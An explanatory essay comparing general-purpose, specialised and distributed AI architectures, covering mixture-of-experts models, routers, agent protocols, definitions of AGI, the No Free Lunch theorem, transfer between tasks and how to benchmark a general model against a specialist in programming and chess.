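# Distributed, specialised or general-purpose machine intelligence: which architecture will dominate and why it matters

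## The three architectures and how to tell which one a system has

Advanced machine intelligence could be one system that does almost everything, many separate systems that each do one thing very well, or a network whose members together do what none of them does alone. Which form dominates affects where regulators look for danger, what companies buy and who gains power. The forms can be hard to tell apart, because a single chat window may use several models and a thousand agents may all be copies of the same model.

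Most AI systems that handle a wide range of tasks are built on a large language model, a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where the model chooses an action and a program carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text.

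A general-purpose system is a single model or agent that handles a wide range of unrelated tasks, including many that nobody built it for. A specialised system serves one task or field and is of little use outside it. A distributed system consists of several AI systems that act separately and whose combined work exceeds what any one of them does. (Engineers also call a single model "distributed" when its computation runs over many machines. That is a fact about hardware, and it has no bearing on the architecture in the present sense.)

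### Two questions

A system's architecture depends on the range of tasks each component can do, how many components act separately, and whether they pool their work. A single component is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks and specialised if it can do only a narrow range. Several components that act separately and pool their work form a distributed system, whether they are narrow or broad. A thousand narrow programs that never interact are a thousand specialised systems.

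"Act separately" needs pinning down, because nearly every piece of software has parts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, give a definition that does the job. Each agent has a history $h_t$ of everything it has done and seen so far, and a decision rule $\pi$, in practice the language model, that turns the history into an action. The environment $E$ returns an observation, and both go onto the end of the history:

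$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

A component acts separately if it has its own history and chooses its actions based on it. A model that searches the web, runs code and checks its own answer is still one agent, because it does all of this in one loop. Two copies of the same model with separate histories are two agents, because they share $\pi$ but not $h$. Their histories diverge quickly, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents' views of the world overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions.

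### The level of the description

The two questions can have different answers for the same technology, depending on whether one examines the model, the product or the whole economy.

The same general-purpose model can underlie all three architectures. A coding product that runs five copies of the model side by side and merges their work is distributed, even though the model is general-purpose. Another firm might give the same model instructions and tools to build a product that only processes insurance claims. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that these additions, which engineers call scaffolding, can reduce a model's generality on other tasks and make it a specialist in practice. If thousands of such products trade services with one another, they form a distributed economy in which every agent is a copy of one general model.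 Tomašev and colleagues count this shared origin as an advantage, since copies of one base model are less likely to work at cross purposes.

So two people may look at the same economy and disagree about whether general-purpose or distributed AI has won because they are describing different levels of it. Their claims mean little unless they say which level they mean.

Ability is usually best measured at the level of the whole product. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for testing a system with its built-in tools and modules, because developers often do not disclose the inner workings and because a test of the bare model would not represent what people use. They concede that the score then depends on the software around the model, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. For questions of architecture, this drawback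 is acceptable as long as nobody credits the model with what its tools did.

### Five cases

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, but it cannot summarise a letter or book a flight. It is a specialised system because it has one component with a narrow range of abilities.

A chatbot that runs on a single model is general-purpose when that model can do a wide range of tasks, such as drafting contracts, explaining tax rules and repairing computer code, all from one conversation history. Adding a search engine or AlphaFold doesn't change the architecture. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure when the chatbot sends it a sequence, but it keeps no history and chooses no actions, so it is a tool and the chatbot is still the only agent.

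A mixture of experts causes more confusion, mostly because of its name. In an ordinary language model every token passes through a large feed-forward block in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with $n$ smaller or equal ones side by side, the "experts", and adds a small network that scores them for each token. As *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) sets out, the layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

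$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{TopK}(s(h))} g_i(h)\, E_i(h)$$

In this formula, $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer (unrelated to the history above), $s(h)$ holds the scores, $E_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(h)$ is the weight that expert $i$ gets from its score. This design lets the model store a great many parameters while using few of them on any one token.

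DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Each of its 61 layers has 384 selectable experts, six of which process a given token, and one shared expert that processes every token. Across all layers, a token passes through 366 of the 23,424 selectable experts. Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral, also activates a small share of its parameters, 52 billion out of 1.05 trillion, and Mistral calls the model general-purpose (Mistral, 2026).

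A mixture-of-experts model is a single system, even if its experts specialise. Each expert receives a list of numbers and returns another list, which the layer immediately adds to those of the other chosen experts. The experts have no history, tools or tasks of their own. The model has one history and produces one next token, so it counts as one actor rather than a network of specialists.

Researchers also disagree about how much the experts specialise. In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a fixed formula assigns experts by the token's identity alone, so the word "bank" reaches the same experts in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reviews earlier analyses in which the choice of experts followed human subject areas only weakly. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives more support to the name "expert". It reports that most experts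 perform small, precise operations, often within one field, and that some come close to being subject specialists, such as one in the open model OLMoE that handles patent and legal citations. Even if every expert were a subject specialist, the classification would not change, because it depends on the number of separate actors.

DeepSeek did use specialists in the ordinary sense, though at an earlier stage. Its engineers trained separate models for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction-following. They then trained the general-purpose model that DeepSeek released to reproduce the behaviour of all of them on outputs it generated itself, a technique called on-policy distillation.

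A product that routes between models has several complete models and a router, which sends each request to one of them. ChatGPT worked this way when GPT-5 launched. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it combined a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chose between them based on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. The router kept learning from signals such as users switching models by hand. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the router as a solution to a confusing menu of models. OpenAI also planned to combine the abilities in a single model.

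Every model behind that router was broad, and one model answered each request. Together they covered hardly more than the best of them did alone, so the product was general-purpose, with a router for speed and cost. If the router had instead chosen between a model limited to tax law and one limited to reading X-rays, the product's range would have exceeded that of either model. It would then count as distributed, but only in a thin sense, because a single model would still handle each task. Users might not notice the difference, since the interface would be the same.

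A team of identical agents has several histories, so it is distributed, and each member is general-purpose. Any member could in principle do any part of the work, but a team can work in parallel and handle more material at once, because each copy has its own limited context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Kim and colleagues built such teams, pairing each of nine models with each of five arrangements. The teams beat the lone agent on some kinds of task and did much worse on others. A team is still distributed in structure even if it does no better than one of its members.

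Tomašev and colleagues describe a team of different agents producing a financial report. One agent, the orchestrator, divides up the task and assigns the parts. It sends a second agent to find news and company filings, has a third extract the revenue and income figures, passes those to a fourth that can run code for the trend analysis, and writes the summary itself. None of the four could produce the report alone. Unlike a router, which only picks a model, an orchestrator keeps working on the task until it has combined the results.

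### How agents connect

The simplest connection is tool use. The model writes a structured request, a program executes it, and the result joins the model's history. Until recently developers had to write custom code for each pairing of a model with a tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives these requests a common format. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024, according to *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026). A sample request in the July 2026 version of the specification calls the tool "search" with the query "otters". It includes the protocol version and the client's identity, so any copy of the server can answer it. The project's main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to its own blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

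Agents also send messages to one another, and it matters which agents are linked. Kim and colleagues distinguish four layouts. In an independent layout, the agents work in isolation and a final step collects their outputs. In a centralised layout, every message goes through an orchestrator. In a decentralised layout, every agent can talk to every other. A hybrid layout has an orchestrator and some direct links between workers. Ten workers need ten links if each connects only to an orchestrator, but 45 if each connects to every other worker.

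Here too, agents that belong to different companies need a shared protocol. Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025, and the first stable version came out in March 2026. An agent publishes an "agent card" that describes its abilities and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol. One example it gives is Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, which hands long-running tasks to agents inside other apps. The foundation hosts A2A, so it has an interest in presenting it favourably.

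Roughly, MCP connects an agent to tools, and A2A connects agents to each other. But the protocol does not determine the architecture, because a "tool" may itself be an agent with its own loop and history. In that case, the two components act separately, whichever protocol they use.

### What AGI means

Much of the argument about architecture is about how to reach artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper for systems that rival the human brain and can work with general knowledge in almost any operation that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001.

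People who use the term "general intelligence" have never agreed on what it means. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort the definitions by whether a system must already do the tasks or be able to learn them, and by the range of tasks, from anything down to the important things humans can do. They doubt that any intelligence, including human intelligence, deserves to be called "general". The distinction between doing and learning matters for architecture because a fixed collection of narrow systems could meet a definition based on doing, but someone would have to build another system to handle a new kind of task.

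*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of that standard, with the largest gap in long-term memory. Newer models have since surpassed both. Burnell and colleagues instead propose ranking a system against a sample of adults with at least a secondary education on ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Their scheme measures what a system accomplishes regardless of how, which makes it the fairest basis for comparing architectures. By this measure, AGI is a system, of one part or many, that at least matches the typical adult in all ten faculties.

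### Four meanings of "dominate"

An architecture can be said to dominate if it is used the most, reaches the highest capability, makes the most consequential decisions, or is the first to reach human-level generality. People switch between these meanings without noticing, which can determine the outcome of an argument.

In a hypothetical country some years from now, a cheap general assistant answers nine of every ten requests that people and firms send to AI. A far more expensive general model beats 99% of people in nine of the ten faculties, but it keeps no lasting record of what it learns and scores below the median on memory. Narrow systems decide who gets a loan, which patient a hospital treats first and how much power each station supplies to the grid. A network of mid-priced agents, some with large memory stores and some with strong reasoning, scores a little above the median in all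 ten faculties, although none of its members does so alone.

Which system dominates depends on the measure. The cheap assistant is used most, and the expensive model is the most capable, outperforming everything else on nearly all hard problems. The narrow systems make the decisions that most change people's lives, and the network is the country's first AGI. The general-purpose architecture therefore leads on two of the four measures, but through two different systems.

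Evidence that an architecture dominates in one sense does not show that it dominates in another. Half a billion downloads a month suggest that developers are connecting models to tools on a large scale, but this is evidence about use and hardly any evidence about capability. Tomašev and colleagues' "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, that general ability may first appear in a network of agents none of which has it alone, is about which architecture gets there first. It could be true even if a single model overtook the network a year later and one company's chatbot still handled most of the traffic.

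## Weighing the arguments for breadth and for specialisation

Whether general-purpose or specialised systems dominate, in any of those four senses, depends largely on whether practice on many tasks makes a system better or worse at each one. Researchers have argued confidently for both answers since the 1950s, but several of their arguments support weaker conclusions than they seem to.

### The case for specialisation

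The most direct recent case for specialisation comes from Goldfeder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun. They argue that if a developer spreads a fixed amount of energy over more tasks, each task gets less, and its share approaches zero as the number of tasks approaches infinity. This is a sound objection to defining AGI as the ability to do literally anything computable, which is how they first use the term. The argument is much weaker against a system that handles ten thousand useful tasks, because that list is finite and because it assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others, which is the point in dispute.

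They also draw on ecology. An organism that copes with many environments has traits suited to each but never the ideal combination for any one of them, so natural selection tends to favour designs tuned to local conditions. They argue that markets will select AI systems in the same way. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, also argue for specialised AI, but they warn of hypertelia, the growth of an organ beyond its usefulness, as in the canines of the sabre-toothed tiger. A tool adapted too closely to one setting may stop working when the setting changes. The analogy therefore favours specialists only where demand for a task is stable.

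AlphaFold is the best evidence for specialisation. Its designers chose the data, network structure and training for one scientific problem, and it set a new standard of accuracy. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun makes the same observation about protein models generally, though he hopes more generic scientific models will follow.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry will probably not match a protein specialist at proteins, though it might if it specialises internally, through routing or dedicated submodels. This exception is large because a mixture-of-experts model counts as a single system. If one such model beat every specialist, general-purpose AI would have won without contradicting their prediction.

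### The No Free Lunch theorem

David Wolpert proved the first No Free Lunch theorems in the 1990s, and people often cite them as proof that general intelligence is impossible.

A simple version concerns sorting things into two classes. Let $X$ be a finite set of inputs and $f$ the true rule that gives each input the label 0 or 1. A learning algorithm $A$ sees a training set $d$, which contains the correct labels of some inputs but not all, and guesses the rest. Let $\text{err}(A, f, d)$ be the share of unseen inputs that it gets wrong. If every rule $f$ that fits the training set is equally likely, then

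$$\mathbb{E}_f\big[\text{err}(A, f, d)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every algorithm } A.$$

Averaged over all possible problems, no method does better than a coin flip on cases it hasn't seen. This is because, if all rules are equally likely, each unseen label is a fair coin flip, independent of every other label, so the training labels carry no information about it.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with an example. Each morning for three days, someone predicts from the previous days whether their oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method, including always predicting the opposite of what happened before, is right every day in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every day in the last.

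The theorem applies equally to specialists and generalists. A protein specialist also averages one half over all possible problems, in most of which proteins fold at random. The theorem therefore implies that every learner needs some assumption about its problems, which engineers call an inductive bias. Concluding that specialists win also requires showing that the assumptions that help with proteins do harm on the other tasks people care about.

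Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, deny that premise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data, $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a string of $n$ random bits,

$$P\big(K(x) \le n - k\big) \le 2^{1-k},$$

so at most one string in about 524,000 has a description that is 20 or more bits shorter than itself. Nearly all the problems in the theorem's average are incompressible noise of this kind, where learning is hopeless for anyone. Real data are different. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of assorted tables of data, and most shrank far below the size that random labels would need.

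Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether networks are biased towards simple patterns even outside the field they were designed for. They turned tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays into images, with one pixel per column, and trained small image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well even though neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated, which made the data a very poor match for the networks' design. They also gave the language model GPT-3 number sequences generated by short formulas, such as $(2+i) \times i$, which produces 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula got longer, and larger versions of the model were more strongly biased towards simple sequences. Even untrained networks with random parameters were biased towards simplicity.

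Wolpert had already objected to replies of this kind. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he explains that he uses the uniform average over problems as a tool for comparing algorithms and never claimed that all problems are equally likely. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it meets, and knowing only that this distribution isn't uniform gives no reason to prefer one algorithm to another. He adds that an earlier attempt to refute the theorem with algorithmic information theory merely assumed a convenient distribution.

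He is right about the logic. But Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that networks suit real problems, because those problems tend to be simple and networks tend towards simple solutions. This doesn't prove that the world will stay regular, but building software doesn't require such proof.

Their reply removes the theorem as an obstacle to broad learners, but it doesn't show that an image network handles flight delays as well as the best method for tables. It is also about learners, whereas much of the argument over architecture is about trained models. Even if one learning algorithm suited every field, developers could still run it separately on each and produce a separate specialist for each. Similarly, Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take both data and a set of assumptions as inputs, so a generic method can use a different bias for each application.

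A developer could even leave the choice of model to software. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if a program picked the best of 100 million candidates using 20,000 test cases, the chosen model's true error would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error.

### How one task helps or harms another

Whether a single trained model should cover many tasks depends on transfer, the effect that training on one task has on another. Transfer is positive if training on the first task lowers the error on the second, and negative if it raises it. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute negative transfer to competition for the model's capacity and to conflicting gradients.

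Suppose a program estimates how long a courier needs for a delivery in two towns. The true average is 10 minutes in the first town and 16 in the second. The program has only one adjustable number, $w$, which serves as its estimate for both, and training reduces the sum of the squared errors:

$$L(w) = (w - 10)^2 + (w - 16)^2$$

Training moves $w$ against the gradient, the slope of this error. The first town contributes $2(w-10)$ to the gradient and the second contributes $2(w-16)$. If $w$ starts at 5, the two contributions are −10 and −22. Both push $w$ upwards, so data from either town improve the estimate for the other. Large networks benefit in the same way from shared features. A network that has learned to detect edges for one image task can reuse that ability in the next.

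At $w = 13$ the contributions are +6 and −6, so they cancel. Training stops there, with the program's answer three minutes off in both towns. The gradients conflict because the program lacks the capacity to represent two different answers. With a second number, it could fit both towns exactly.

So far, sharing has only done harm in the end, because the program had the true averages. Real data are noisy. Suppose individual deliveries scatter around their town's average with a variance of 4, and the program has $n$ records from each town. An estimate from one town's records alone has an expected squared error of $4/n$. Pooling the two towns' records doubles the data and cuts the error from noise to $2/n$, but adds a fixed error of $\Delta^2/4$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference between the towns' averages.

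| Difference between towns | Records per town | Error, separate estimates | Error, pooled estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 1 | 4.00 | 2.25 |
| 1 minute | 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 minute | 100 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 6 minutes | 1 | 4.00 | 11.00 |

When the towns are similar and records are few, pooling the records gives better estimates. With more than eight records per town, separate estimates are better, even though the towns differ by only a minute. So a specialist should do best on a task that has plenty of its own data and little in common with other tasks, and a generalist should do best on tasks that have little data but are related to many others.

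A large network has the capacity to share what its tasks have in common and keep what differs separate, much as the courier program could with one number for the typical delivery and another for the gap between the towns. For negative transfer, Goldfeder and colleagues rely on an overview from 2017, when networks were far smaller than they are today. Negative transfer can still occur, but limited capacity is probably less of a constraint now.

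Stein's paradox, a result in statistics, is a more surprising argument for pooling, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues present it fairly although it goes against them. When three or more quantities are estimated at once, a method that combines all the data can achieve a lower total expected squared error than separate estimates do, whatever the true values are and even if the quantities are unrelated. The error on any single quantity may still rise, so a good average across many tasks can hide one task that pooling has made worse. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the paradox does not account for the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from.

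### Four arguments that are mostly not about accuracy

Their own case has four parts, the first of which is that large general models are more vulnerable to attack. The standard way to protect private training data adds a little noise to every parameter, so more parameters mean more noise. To stop attackers from planting malicious examples, engineers discard outliers, but in a model with many parameters honest data are also widely scattered, which makes the malicious examples harder to pick out. A longer input gives an attacker more room for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. These three weaknesses come from size, and a specialised model can also be very large. Only the fourth comes from breadth, because a general model needs very mixed data, largely from the open web, where bad material is hard to spot.

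Their second argument comes from engineering. Programmers build complex systems out of modules with narrow, well-defined jobs, so that they can test each module alone and give it no more access than it needs. Cryptographers have been able to study the hash function SHA-256 for decades because it does one thing. The argument is strong, but it supports narrow products more than narrow models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure generality by the number of tasks that outside users can request, so a broad language model counts as specialised if its owner lets people use it only to translate.

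The third argument is economic. Adam Smith found that pin-making became more productive when a factory split it into eighteen operations, and David Ricardo showed that even a weaker producer is worth employing at what it does relatively well. Suppose a general model can review ten contracts or five X-rays in an hour, while a specialist can review one contract or four X-rays. The general model is faster at both, but in the time it takes to read one X-ray, it could review two contracts. The specialist could review only a quarter of a contract in the time it takes to read one, so it should read the X-rays. This holds while the general model's time is scarce, but its owner can run more copies, and the choice then depends on how much each model's computation costs.

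The fourth argument comes from sociology. Émile Durkheim thought that the division of labour binds societies together, and that professional bodies could settle conflicts and set standards. El-Mhamdi and colleagues see the web's standards organisations as an example of such bodies in software. They contrast these with the company towns of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, where one firm tried to be employer, landlord, priest and police officer, and did the job badly. A firm with one AI for everything might do as badly, but the analogy is about the firm and has little bearing on how well the model works.

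These four arguments are reasons why people might want specialised systems, but a society could accept all of them and still find that the general model gave better answers.

### The case for breadth

The best-known argument on the other side comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he looked back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers made early gains by building their own knowledge into their programs, but later lost to general methods of search and learning that kept improving as computers got faster.

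Goldfeder and colleagues accept this lesson, but they disagree with the many people who take it as a prediction that general-purpose systems will win. They argue that scaling makes a designer's knowledge of a field less useful, but that the system still benefits from concentrating on that field. Future engineers may need to know less about proteins to build a protein model, but the model will still benefit from training only on proteins.

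A general learning method can produce specialised systems. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, shogi and Go, with almost no human knowledge of the games beyond their rules, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

The reply doesn't account for where training data come from. A chess program can generate training data by playing itself as many millions of times as its owner can pay for. Most work offers no comparable source of data, and a narrow system with little data can't make much use of a bigger computer.

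AI researcher Richard Ngo built his argument around this gap in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He distinguished between a system that learns each task by training on it and one that learns general skills it can apply to tasks with little or no further training. Ngo expected the first approach to achieve a lot where developers can collect enough examples. He thought it would fail for jobs such as running a company, which takes years, depends on a great deal of context, and can't be repeated a million times. A system would have to start such a job already competent, as people do. The courier example also suggests that tasks with fewer records gain more from training on related tasks.

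Everyone agrees that the second kind of ability would be valuable, but they disagree about how much of it today's language models have. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun argues that their breadth owes a lot to the first route. Developers pay experts to write answers, train the model on them, and repeat this for as many kinds of question as they can afford. They can't cover every possible question, so the model can still respond to an unusual version of an easy question with nonsense. If he is right, a general-purpose model is closer to a very long list of trained skills than it looks. He grants that this is less of a problem for mathematical proofs and computer programs, because software can check the model's attempts without an expert.

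Goldfeder and colleagues also object that language models accumulate errors. If each token has an independent chance $e$ of being wrong, a text of $n$ tokens is right with probability $(1-e)^n$. At an error rate of 1%, a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance of being correct. Models now routinely write working programs much longer than that, so they must either make errors far less often or repair many of them. The formula's main flaw is that it doesn't allow for repair.

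### Adaptation, and the quarrel over "general"

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires a new skill. They leave open who decides which tasks are useful.

This is an odd conclusion for an argument against generality, because a system that could quickly learn any useful task would be general-purpose by almost anyone's standard, even if it then became a specialist in each. To build it, Goldfeder and colleagues favour self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from the structure of unlabelled data, as a source of generic knowledge. LeCun likewise hopes for a generic model pretrained on data from many sources, which scientists would then tune with the few measurements they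 have. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the idea that one architecture will suffice and want several kinds of model working together, but their view of the value of broad learning before narrow practice is close to Ngo's.

A public quarrel in December 2025 made the two camps seem further apart. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides. LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, and that people think they are general only because they can't see what they are unable to do. He said, for example, that humans are bad at chess because they lack the memory and speed to explore many lines of play, and that cheap machines beat them.

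Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded the No Free Lunch point that any finite system must specialise to some degree around what it learns from. But he argued that the human brain and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines, which could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. On chess, he found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

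Goldfeder and colleagues replied in their paper that universal intelligence means acting intelligently in every computable environment, while general intelligence in Hassabis's sense means being able to adapt to any computable task with unlimited resources. They argue that humans have neither, because their resources are always limited. With a finite lifetime and memory, a person can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems.

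LeCun's side has the stronger argument on this point, because Turing-completeness is a very weak requirement. An ordinary desktop computer meets it, apart from having finite memory, and that doesn't make the computer intelligent. But the chess example doesn't establish much either. It shows that humans are far from the best possible chess players, but they could still be able to do an enormous range of things. Hassabis's strongest point is the 747. Human evolution didn't select for aircraft design, yet people learned to do it, which is the kind of ability Ngo had in mind.

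LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about machines than about terminology. LeCun told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains. According to Fortune (2026), both argued at Davos in January 2026 that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" it.

### What changed minds in the past

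The field has swung between breadth and specialisation several times, and each time a concrete result moved it.

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver on the idea that any problem is a search, so a program that can generate candidate solutions and check them can solve anything. According to LeCun, they had not realised that the search is usually intractable. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to compare, and with 20 cities he has about 60 quadrillion. This failure is evidence against general systems that bring no assumptions to a problem, but it is little evidence against a broad system that has learned from data which candidates are worth trying.

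Expert systems took the opposite course. Researchers at Stanford took one narrow field at a time and wrote down what its specialists know as hundreds of if-then rules. Their program MYCIN recommended antibiotics, and in a blind comparison published in 1979, outside experts rated its advice on meningitis at least as highly as that of Stanford's specialists. Results like this attracted commercial investment in the 1980s. Companies then found that the rules were expensive to write and maintain, and that the programs failed badly on cases just outside them. Specialisation had worked but hand-written knowledge had not scaled, which fits the distinction Goldfeder and colleagues draw.

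Deep learning removed the need for hand-written knowledge, but at first each system still did only one job. In 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. LeCun recalls that companies deployed such networks within months, and that speech recognition on phones had switched to neural networks within eighteen months of the first papers. Although these systems did different jobs, their designs were converging. Goldblum and colleagues describe how separate hand-made methods for text and images gave way to a few types of neural network, and then largely to the transformer, on which today's language models run.

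Work on text renewed the case for breadth. LeCun had spent a decade trying to get networks to learn about the world by predicting video, and he admits he was surprised that simple prediction worked so well for language. In 2018, Google's BERT learned first from unlabelled text and then, with a little extra training for each, set records on eleven language tasks. Two years later, OpenAI's GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without extra training. It matched systems tuned for the task on some tests but fell well short on many others. This learning from examples was the first widely noticed sign of Ngo's second kind of ability in a language model.

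Both a narrow system and a broad one had breakthroughs in 2020, AlphaFold in predicting protein structures and GPT-3 in handling many small language tasks. Their tasks differed in roughly the same way as those in the courier example. Biologists had spent half a century determining well over 100,000 protein structures, and anyone could score a prediction against a measured structure. Most of the language tasks had no comparable archive of their own.

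## Comparing a general model with a specialist on the same task

AlphaFold and GPT-3 performed different tasks, so their successes in 2020 could not show whether specialised or general models were better. That requires a comparison on the same task, which can answer either of two questions. A researcher may want to know whether specialising a given model improves it, and can find out by comparing the model with its own specialised version. A buyer wants to know whether the best available specialist beats the best general model. The answers often differ. For example, training a model on medical text can make it much better at medicine but still leave it worse than a newer general model from another company.

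### Conditions for a fair test

Both systems should get the same tools and the same test items, which neither has seen before. The tester should use the newest version of each system, report what each answer costs, and measure how often each system fails as well as its average score. Leaving out any of these can reverse the result.

Unseen test items matter because published questions and answers end up in training data. General models train on much of the public web, and a model that has trained on the answers to an exam will do well on it whatever its ability. But a new test can also favour one side. People bring different questions to different products, so a test made from one product's traffic suits that product.

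With identical items, the tester can also check whether a difference is more than luck. McNemar's test ignores every item that both systems get right or both get wrong. If the systems are equally good, each of the remaining $n$ items is like a coin flip, so the probability that all of them favour the same system is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n.$$

If a general model and a specialist are equally likely to win each item, the chance that one of them wins all four items is one in eight, so a 4–0 result is weak evidence that the winner is better. A 6–0 result is needed to get below the usual 5% threshold.

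Unequal tools change what a test measures. A clinical product with a searchable library of journals will probably beat a general model that has no internet access, but the library would explain the advantage. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, includes one where models do clinical calculations without a calculator. A low score on that test reflects the model's arithmetic, but it would mislead a hospital whose product has a built-in calculator.

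The amount of computation each model uses matters because extra attempts can look like greater ability. If a program can recognise a correct answer and each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of solving a problem within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem per attempt would solve about 88% of them within twenty attempts, and would seem better than a model that solves 80% in one. Using more computation may also improve accuracy very little. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinical agents were modestly more accurate than the bare models but in some settings used more than ten times as many tokens.

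Results become outdated quickly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 language models and gave OpenAI's o3, at a low reasoning setting, an Elo rating of only 758 against chess engines. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, which uses a different scale, rates o3 at 1334 and the top general model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2243. On that scale, using o3 to represent the best general models would underestimate the top one by about 900 points.

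A model's average strength can hide rare failures. On the same table, 99.5% of GPT-6 Astra's moves are legal at the first attempt. If illegal attempts were independent of each other, $0.995^{40} \approx 0.82$, so nearly one in five games of 40 moves would contain at least one. The rules of chessbenchllm allow one retry, and a second illegal move loses the game. In practice such errors cluster, and *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that they become more frequent late in the game, especially among weaker models. An ordinary chess program doesn't have this problem because it picks from a generated list of legal moves.

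### Programming

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) is one of the most detailed comparisons of a general model with a specialist. It tested OpenAI's own models on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a secondary-school contest with six problems and a maximum score of 600 points.

The specialist, o1-ioi, started as o1, a general model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI continued this training on hard programming problems and then built a strategy for the contest by hand. For each part of a problem, the system wrote 10,000 candidate programs and ran them on 256 test inputs the model had also generated. It grouped programs with identical outputs and ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests. It submitted at most 50 programs per problem, the same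 limit human contestants have.

OpenAI also simulated contests on the website CodeForces, which show what each step added:

| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile among competitors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1 with extra training on code (o1-ioi) | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi with the full hand-built strategy | 2214 | 98 |
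| o3 | 2724 | 99.8 |

Specialisation raised the rating by 541 points, and about three quarters of that came from choosing among candidates rather than from the extra training. At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points, in the middle of the human field. Submitting fifty randomly chosen programs would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the submission limit to 10,000, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model could therefore write programs good enough for a gold medal, but the system often failed to select them.

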